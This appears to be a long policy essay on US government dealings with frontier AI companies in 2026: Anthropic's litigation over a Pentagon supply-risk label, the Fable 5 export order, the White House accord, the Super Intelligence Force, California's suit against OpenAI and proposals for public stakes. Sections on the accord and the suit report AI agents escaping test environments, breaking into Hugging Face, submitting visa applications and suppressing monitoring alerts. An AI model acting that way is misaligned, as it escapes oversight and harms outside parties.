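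On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also addressed the point that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

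The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They disagree more clearly about motive. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. majority found that officials excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

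For now, Anthropic has defeated the section 3252 designation and the wider boycott, but its exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department had nearly finished moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act lets the government force a company to remove a model's restrictions.

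### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The government's case is that voters choose the president and Congress but not a company's chief executive, so a supplier should not be able to forbid a military use that the law permits, however good its reasons. The same rule has to apply to suppliers with worse judgement than Anthropic's. Another company might refuse to let its model help defend an ally that its owner disliked.

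Anthropic's limits also raised practical concerns. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to plan an operation that depended on such a call. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to the use.

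At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the department's lack of trust in its supplier might be reason enough to exclude that supplier (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses once the military depends on it.

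Anthropic accepts that the department can buy from someone else, but complains that it also tried to turn other customers against the company. A refusal to sell hardly stops the department if rivals offer similar models, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She thought the 2018 law targets deception and subversion, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

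"All lawful uses" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because in a secret programme the executive branch decides much of what the law allows, and outsiders may not learn of its interpretation for years. A supplier's refusal can at least draw public attention to a question that Congress hasn't settled.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about punishment, because the department could have let the contract end, and Lin found no sign that it had seriously considered anything milder than exclusion. On purchasing, the department's argument is stronger, since no company has a right to its business. The dispute would be harder if one company's model were far ahead of the rest, because a refusal by the only capable supplier would amount to a veto. The government may already have been somewhat dependent on Anthropic. By mid-April, weeks after Trump's ban and with Lin's injunction in force,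 the National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Mythos.

### What officials cannot seize

Even if the courts let the government take over a company, the government might not get what it wanted, as jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier company, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Unlike a steel mill, a frontier company has no fixed process that new managers can follow. Much of its success depends on the judgement of a few researchers who know which experiments are worth trying but often can't write that knowledge down. A seized model would also lose its lead within a few months as rivals released better ones.

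The essay describes a hypothetical in which the government forces a company to retrain a model. Employees stop working late, write more cautiously and spend time protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior researchers leave, which is easy because they are already rich and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Investors worry about political interference, and the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government lends the company money and gains control of it, but by then it is no longer at the frontier.

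This is an invented scenario, and the evidence on departures supports only parts of it. The best example is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and built a company that caught up with it. OpenAI's 2023 board crisis shows that the threat of a mass departure can force a board to reverse a decision, though those employees had jobs waiting at Microsoft. But Meta's expensive recruits did not quickly return it to the front, which suggests that teams hold some knowledge that is lost when individuals move.

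Military contracts have caused fewer departures. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen reportedly resigned, and Google let the contract expire. In February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI's head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal, but OpenAI is still one of the two leading companies. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court while keeping their jobs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Staff can therefore put pressure on a company without leaving, though this did not stop OpenAI's contract.

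None of these cases involved a government takeover, so we can't tell from them how many people would leave if one happened. Much would depend on whether they could work elsewhere. Researchers who dislike one company's government contract can join a rival, but if every American frontier company had to accept the same terms, those who objected would have to give up frontier work or move abroad. Researchers' bargaining power may also shrink as AI does more of the research, because more of a company's capability would then be in its models, which officials could seize.

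Staff can also resist an order to build something much more effectively than an order to stop. Retraining a model takes skilled people who are willing to do it well, but a few employees can switch one off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

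## How far have the US government and the companies been joined in practice?

By December 2026 the US government had tested several companies' models before release, used at least one for intelligence work, forced two off the market for part of June and signed a safety agreement with six companies. It had no general right to see a new model before release or to block its release. Most of these arrangements needed the companies' consent. The clearest exception was the order against Fable 5, which relied on export controls.

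| Arrangement | Who decides | Is it binding? | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rules, 2023 to January 2025 | Officials decided what to ask for | Yes | Prosecution was possible |
| Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The company | No | No set penalty |
| Intelligence agencies' use of Mythos | The agency as buyer, Anthropic as seller | Only as a contract | The agency can go elsewhere or press for access |
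| Access 30 days before release | The company | No | No set penalty |
| The June 2026 order on Fable 5 | Federal officials | Yes | Fines or prison under export law |
| White House accord of September 2026 | The companies | No | No penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | Officials who answer to the president | It has no legal powers of its own | Its members' agencies could act |
| California's suit against OpenAI | A state judge | A court order would be | Contempt of court |

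### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

Biden's 2023 order covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any public model was then known to have used. Developers had to report their test results, but officials had no power under the order to block a model's release, even if the results were alarming. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, started turning the order into standing rules, according to the Cairo Review. It had not finished when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

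The government's voluntary testing of AI models has continued under the Trump administration. The AI Safety Institute began in 2023, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since joined the scheme, but Meta has not. The Commerce Department published a web page announcing the three new participants, then soon took it down. The Cairo Review sees the removal as a sign of how sensitive the subject had become, since officials were still arguing about how to handle models like Mythos and had no clear legal framework for doing so.

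The center can tell a company what it found, but the company still decides whether to release a model. Companies have their own reasons to take part. Government specialists know classified details about weapons that companies cannot look up, and an outside test is useful evidence if something later goes wrong. Those reasons weaken if a company expects a bad result, which is when the public would most want the test.

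### Mythos and the intelligence agencies

Mythos is valuable to the National Security Agency (NSA) because finding security holes helps the agency both break into foreign networks and protect American government ones. Anthropic had offered to work with the government to "help defend against the risk of these models". The Cairo Review concludes from the NSA's reported search for weaknesses in Chinese networks that this cooperation was well under way, and presumes that the purpose was to prepare for future offensive operations. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War already allowed offensive cyber work, so this use probably needed no special exception.

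Anthropic decides who can have Mythos, while the agency decides how to use it, and their aims can conflict. Anthropic gave the model to companies responsible for critical software so that they could repair weaknesses, but an agency that wants to enter foreign networks benefits when some weaknesses go unrepaired. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a particular flaw or keep it for spying, but that procedure wasn't designed to decide who should have a model that can find thousands more.

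The NSA is also part of the Department of War, whose leaders were trying to exclude Anthropic over its contract terms. The NSA was using Mythos, Anthropic's most sensitive product, while another part of the department called the company a threat to national security. The NSA's interest in Mythos gave Anthropic some protection, but it also gave the government a stronger reason to insist on access if Anthropic ever refused it.

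### Thirty days before release

The White House tried to formalize its early access in spring 2026. It withdrew a planned executive order in late May, then issued a slightly modified version. The Cairo Review attributes this to disagreement within the administration about how the government should relate to the leading companies.

Under the order, companies that build the most capable models can voluntarily give the government access 30 days before release. Officials run classified tests and promise to keep the company's information confidential. The White House rejected a licensing system, which would have required companies to get permission before releasing a model. The Cairo Review calls the result "state access without formal state control".

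Companies may find it harder to refuse the government early access in practice than they formally should. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around major launches. The government also buys these companies' models and can restrict where they sell them, so few would want to annoy it over a month's access, particularly after what happened to Fable 5.

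The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a 30-day wait could use up a quarter of a company's lead over them. The delay may be shorter, because the government can run its tests alongside the company's own. But a company that cooperates by waiting loses time to a rival that does not. This is a fairly strong argument for a compulsory rule, which would impose the same wait on both.

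The argument against a compulsory rule is that it would give officials power over every launch. A federal judge found in August that officials had used their existing powers to punish Anthropic for criticising them. The Cairo Review expects safety advocates to find the voluntary route too weak without mandatory tests, and opponents of regulation to worry that it makes government gatekeeping seem normal.

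The order also makes the government an early user of the models it tests. If officials discover during the 30 days that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers, they have reason both to warn the company and to start using the model themselves. Because the tests are classified, outsiders will find it hard to tell which reason officials acted on.

### How officials stopped Fable 5

Fable 5 was Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5. The 12 June order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon's cloud business. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

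The order applied to foreigners because it relied on export controls, and no federal statute lets officials recall an unsafe model from American customers. But Anthropic had only 90 minutes to comply, and an online service cannot easily work out every user's nationality in that time, so the order had the effect of a general recall. Anthropic obeyed but objected in public. Refusing would have risked heavy fines, and prison for anyone who broke the rules wilfully.

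The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. If Anthropic was right that other public models could do the same things, the order removed one product and left the danger in place. But there is a case for acting first and investigating afterwards when a model is this good at finding security holes, and officials may have known something they could not reveal. The Cairo Review says they may have had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos's capabilities, but doubts that this was the main reason for the order.

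None of the companies involved was neutral. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. Amazon, as Anthropic's investor and host, stood to lose from a shutdown, but it is also a rival. Its warning may have been proper, but it shows that a competitor can trigger a government order that the target has an hour and a half to obey.

It is also unclear who in the government made the decision. In the Cairo Review's view, several agencies took part, probably including the NSA alongside the Commerce Department and White House officials. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions within three weeks. The quick reversal is consistent with Anthropic's account of a limited problem, but also with a serious problem that Anthropic had fixed.

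The Cairo Review predicted that the affair would strengthen the case for a formal review process, clearer authority and mandatory reporting. By early December the government had adopted none of these for frontier models. The article also warned that each improvised intervention gives customers a reason to prefer open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, which Washington cannot switch off. That incentive would be weaker if companies and their customers knew in advance what could trigger an order and how to appeal.

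### The White House accord

The next big step was voluntary. Over the summer of 2026, several companies had disclosed that their models had entered computer systems without permission. The most serious case was in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four other cases and Meta one. In a September poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The industry was also arguing openly about whether to slow down.

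On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman. The text takes up one page and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

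1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff have fixed the problems found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
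4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Duball gives the document's other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it has no legal force or penalties, and it had no deadlines when the companies signed it. The text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company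 can refuse to join without any formal consequence. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest owners of AI computing power, attended the meeting but did not sign, although one of them had raised the alarm about Fable 5.

Though weak, the accord covers more of a model's development than the 30-day route does. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so a check just before public release might have come too late. The accord's first layer applies during training, when such tests take place. The government therefore relies on the companies' promises about training, the period it can see least, and on voluntary access to the model shortly before release. Its compulsory powers apply mainly where foreigners are involved.

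Internal controls also work only if managers act on the warnings they produce. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings several months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems. An internal team like the one in the second layer would not have helped much if executives had dismissed its warnings too. The board committee is supposed to address this, since the auditors report to it as well as to managers. At Meta, Google and xAI, however, the founders have enough votes to replace the board.

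The promises could indirectly acquire some legal force. American consumer-protection law forbids companies from deceiving the public about what they do, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken public promises as deception. If a signatory advertised its audits and did not carry them out, a regulator might have a case. Vague promises are harder to enforce this way, and Zuckerberg's description of what the companies had agreed to, "robust internal controls", is rather vague.

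The companies have influence over the government too. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman, who signed the agreement for OpenAI beside Trump, gave $25 million with his wife. The donations do not show that anyone bought a lenient agreement, and Trump had other reasons to want one, including his support for rapid construction of data centres.

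### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He named no members and does not appear to have created it. Instead, he announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

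Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Super Intelligence Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has neither a budget nor any authority from Congress. It cannot license a model or fine anyone. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with groups including AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

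The Force's leaders have considerable power in their other jobs. Michael's department buys AI and can exclude a supplier. Ferguson's commission can demand documents and sue. When Trump appointed him, the commission was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that had escaped from tests. He had also attended the signing of the accord. A company that tells the Force about its problems is therefore telling an official who may later sue it. That could encourage prompt action or lead the company to say less.

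The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the members commissioned a study from the president's council of science and technology advisers. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, dangers from biological and other dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), and "model control and accountability". Clayton told an interviewer that the Force had also set up protocols and committees at the meeting, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

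Under the most practical of these plans, Michael is to build a reporting channel for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, while Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the Force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the Force's leaders warned companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". They did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The reporting channel would restore part of what the 2023 order required, but companies would have no legal duty to report.

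On 3 December the Force met the six signatories, and they agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, a weaker commitment than the others, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

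These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. But the auditors will arrive up to a month before the minimum standards, which each company writes for itself, so at first the auditors may have little to measure a company against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish.

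The December meeting also produced a joint reassurance from officials and companies. They repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about the security of cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A joint statement gives outsiders less assurance than two separate opinions would, though the assessment may well be right.

### California's suit against OpenAI

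California was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in. Within about a day of the White House signing, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, reports that the state was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law.

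Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of knowingly developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's office argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

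OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It said that since the incident it had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework to spot agents that depart from its instructions. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures give some support to the complaint about being singled out, but it is less persuasive as a defence because other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's own conduct safe.

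California's main legal theory is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal wrong that covers things like pollution and blocked roads. Courts disagree about what else it covers. A California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim in 2017 against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one in 2021 against an opioid maker. Nuisance law suits the case in one respect, because it protects people who never bought the product. But a judge applying it would have to decide what counts as a safe way to test a frontier model, with no detailed federal standard to follow.

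The federal and California governments want different things from OpenAI. Trump favours self-policing and rapid expansion, while Bonta wants enforceable limits. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But California has more direct power over OpenAI than the Super Intelligence Force does, because the state's attorney general had already bargained for the safety committee that can halt the company's releases. If Bonta wins, a state judge could change how OpenAI tests models that it sells worldwide, whatever the White House prefers.

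When more than one government can act, the public has a second chance if one of them is too close to a company or too timid to act. It also makes coordination harder. The suit draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Michael's planned warning system needs companies to volunteer that kind of information quickly, and their lawyers will now warn that anything they report could become evidence against them in California.

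## Should the public own part of the AI companies?

The White House accord and California's lawsuit are about how AI companies behave, not who profits from them. In 2026 a socialist senator, a Republican president and the head of OpenAI all suggested that the public should own shares in the companies. Two critics of the industry proposed full public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if they fail financially.

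| Proposal | Size of stake | How the public gets it | Votes | Who gets the money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders's bill | 50 percent of every large AI company | A tax paid in new shares | Half of all votes | Residents, through payments and services | In a Senate committee |
| OpenAI's reported offer | Up to 5 percent of each leading company | A donation | Not announced | Households, through a public fund | No agreement announced |
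| Trump's "partnership" | Not stated | Negotiation | Not announced | Households, by a route still undecided | No plan published |
| Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan | All of OpenAI and Anthropic | Takeover after financial failure | All | No payout, but public AI services | Neither company has failed |

### Sanders's 50 percent

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares until the government held half of every class. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, so its existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Google and other companies that also have other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

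Taking half of every class of shares would end the founders' control. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from about 60 percent to about 30 percent. A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the government's votes and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any measure that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

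The commission's independence is less certain. The president would appoint its seven members from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House submit. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would write every list, although no more than four members could belong to the same party. The president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but the Supreme Court has weakened such protections since 2020.

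The bill also bars the commission from using its votes to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies, presumably to prevent a cartel. But Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and voting for the same pause at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could well break the rule. So even owning half of every company might not solve the problem that none of them wants to slow down alone.

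The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes a one-time tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but companies would also have to match every later share issue with an equal number of shares for the fund. Suppose a company sells investors $10 billion of new shares at a fair price. It must then give the fund another $10 billion of shares for free, at the expense of everyone who already owned shares. The fund owns half of those earlier shares, so it bears $5 billion of the cost and gains $5 billion overall, which the earlier private owners lose.

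Frontier companies raise tens of billions of dollars at a time, so this would give them a strong reason to borrow instead or to build less. That incentive lends some support to the critics who told The Center Square that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore, though the bill has rules to stop companies from escaping the tax by moving their legal home abroad.

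Sanders's office expects the fund to hold $7 trillion of shares and pay out 5 percent a year, or more than $1,000 for each person. Congress would have to approve the spending. The fund would not have to sell shares to pay for it, but if it sold none, most of the cash would have to come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividends as the government, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the public to get $350 billion. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that he does not expect normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time".

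The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it and appears to have gone no further. BillTrack50 (2026) lists only one sponsor, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### OpenAI's 5 percent and Trump's partnership

Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper proposing a public wealth fund, and in July the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The plan is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents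 a yearly dividend.

Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about public ownership. A source denied that Anthropic had discussed a stake with the administration (The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*), although Anthropic has suggested sovereign wealth funds as a policy.

Trump said on 5 June that pieces of the AI companies "could be given to the American public" and that he had spoken to all of them. This surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a wealth fund. Neither plan had become policy by early December.

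The administration already owns stakes in about 20 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The most persuasive example of public ownership has been Intel, where the government paid $20.47 a share. By July 2026, the price had risen by nearly 400 percent since the deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That would make the government's shares, bought for $8.9 billion, worth more than $40 billion.

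Intel is a weaker precedent for AI companies than this profit suggests. Chip shares had risen strongly across the industry, and the public gets no cash from the gain until the government sells. The government could also exchange grants for shares, because Congress had already set aside CHIPS Act money for Intel, and Intel needed it. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such grants to convert and can raise money elsewhere, so a deal with them would probably need a new law, even if they gave their shares away. The Intel stake is also passive, so it doesn't show whether officials would use votes wisely.

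### What if the companies fail?

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders would wait to see whether investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic before putting the companies' work under public control. In an August 2026 essay for *The Guardian*, also published on Schneier on Security, they argue that expensive models lose their value within months and that free open-weight rivals keep prices down. If investors leave, Schneier and Sanders want Congress to turn the companies' research into national laboratories, while local or regional public utilities run the computing. Executives and investors would get no generous exit payments, and researchers would earn civil-service salaries.

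Taking over a company after it failed would avoid the largest legal cost, because the government would owe the owners far less than it would today. It would also preserve a service that people use, even if nobody can profit from it. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should get ownership in return.

Buying the AI companies might not get the government the computing or the researchers it wants. Most of the computing that Schneier and his co-author want to turn into a utility belongs to cloud companies, which might be financially healthy, and researchers could leave for those companies rather than accept civil-service pay. If the AI companies failed, they would be cheaper to buy, but there might also be less worth buying.

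OpenAI and Anthropic also look less likely to fail than they did in March 2026. *After the AI Crash* (2026), published that month, contrasts their 2025 revenues of $13 billion and $4 billion with the $650 billion a year that J.P. Morgan analysts thought the industry would need to justify its investment. By late November, the two companies' annualised revenue was about $150 billion, still far short of $650 billion, but investors have not rejected either company. Building public AI from scratch is a separate option that does not depend on any company failing.

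### What would 5 percent be worth?

OpenAI was reportedly worth roughly $1.4 trillion in September 2026. A 5 percent stake in a company of that value would be worth $70 billion, or about $206 for each of the roughly 340 million US residents. If a fund holding the stake earned and paid out 5 percent a year, each person would get about $10 a year.

Other companies would add to this. Sanders estimates that half of the industry is worth $7 trillion, which implies $14 trillion for all of it. A five percent stake would be worth about $2,060 a person and would pay each person about $103 a year. Alaska can pay far more because its fund is large for its population. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* puts the Alaska fund at $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each resident. The fund's 2025 dividend was $1,000.

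The same $70 billion could give the fund very different amounts of control. If it held ordinary shares in a company where every share has one vote, it would have 5 percent of the votes. It could speak at shareholder meetings and might decide a close vote, but it could not stop the company from releasing a model, because shareholders mostly elect directors and leave such decisions to managers. If founders held a majority of the votes, the fund's votes could not change the outcome.

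With non-voting shares, the fund would receive the same 5 percent of the profits but have no say in the company's decisions. A single veto share, like the golden share in U.S. Steel, could pay no profits but would let the government block any decision listed in its terms, such as the release of a dangerous model or the sale of the company. In *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, Deutscher (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether officials would seek a veto share from AI companies. OpenAI and the administration have not said which kind of share they discussed.

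### The case for public ownership

Sanders's bill calls AI "a public resource" because companies trained their models on books, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people wrote, mostly without asking or paying them. This is a good reason to think the companies owe somebody compensation. It is less clear that they owe it to American residents in particular, since people all over the world wrote the training data, or that they should pay it in shares. The comparison with Alaska's oil is also imperfect, because Alaska owns the oil under its land but the US government does not own most of the writing in a training set.

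Sharing the gains is a stronger reason for public ownership. If AI replaces a lot of paid work, income will move from workers to the owners of AI companies, and most people own few shares or none. A public stake would be a kind of insurance because it would grow in value in that case, and it would cost taxpayers little if AI fell short of expectations.

A tax could do much of this without making the state a shareholder. Axios mentions proposals to tax AI companies' pre-tax income or tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The government already takes 21 percent of taxable corporate profits, which is a bit like owning a large non-voting stake. But a profits tax collects little from a company that spends everything it earns on growth, even if the company's rising value makes its shareholders very rich. Owning shares would give the public part of that gain immediately, although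 only on paper.

Supporters also want the public to have a say in decisions. Sanders argues that a few billionaires should not decide the future of AI "behind closed doors", and his bill would give the public real power over who runs the companies, which a 5 percent stake would not. But even with half the votes, the public would influence a company through directors who meet occasionally, whereas a law could directly require a company to test or hold back certain models. Altman himself wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", which is an argument for legislation.

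### Can a government regulate a company it owns?

A government that owns shares loses money when it restricts a company's product. Suppose officials delay a model and the $1.4 trillion company loses a tenth of its value. The government would lose $7 billion on a 5 percent stake, which is small compared with yearly federal spending of about $7 trillion. It would lose $70 billion on the 50 percent stake Sanders proposed.

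The political incentive may matter more than the budget. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that Trump pointed to the Intel deal and said he "should be a stockbroker". A president who boasts about a share price won't want his own regulators to bring it down. The government has already accepted a more direct conflict of interest over chips. AMD and Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences, so it earns more when officials allow more sales, even though the licences exist to protect national security.

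Ownership might instead make officials stricter, as Universal Asset Owners suggests, because they would be blamed if a company the public partly owned caused harm. That could happen after a serious accident, but until then officials would see the rising share price every day and not the risk.

If the government owned part of only one company, it would gain when that company's rivals did badly, and every order it gave against a rival would look suspect. Altman's idea of equal stakes in all the leading companies would reduce that problem, but it would still give the government an interest in protecting those companies against newcomers and free open-weight models.

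### Would the companies be buying leniency?

News of OpenAI's offer came six days after the company delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit.

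The timing is weak evidence of a bribe, because Altman had been suggesting the idea since early 2025, long before that delay or Sanders's bill. But the offer carries a risk whatever his motives. When a company offers billions of dollars in shares to the officials who decide when it can release its models, both sides can have leniency in mind without mentioning it.

The government could also pressure companies to give up a stake. Semafor's reporter thought the export controls on Anthropic might become a step towards one if Trump decided to threaten companies instead of persuading them. A tax set by Congress is better than a gift in this respect because every company above the threshold would owe the same percentage, so none could offer more in exchange for a favour.

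A public stake could also make a bailout more likely, since ministers would be reluctant to let the investment become worthless. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but it does not stop Congress from bailing them out with other money.

### Sacks's warning about fusion

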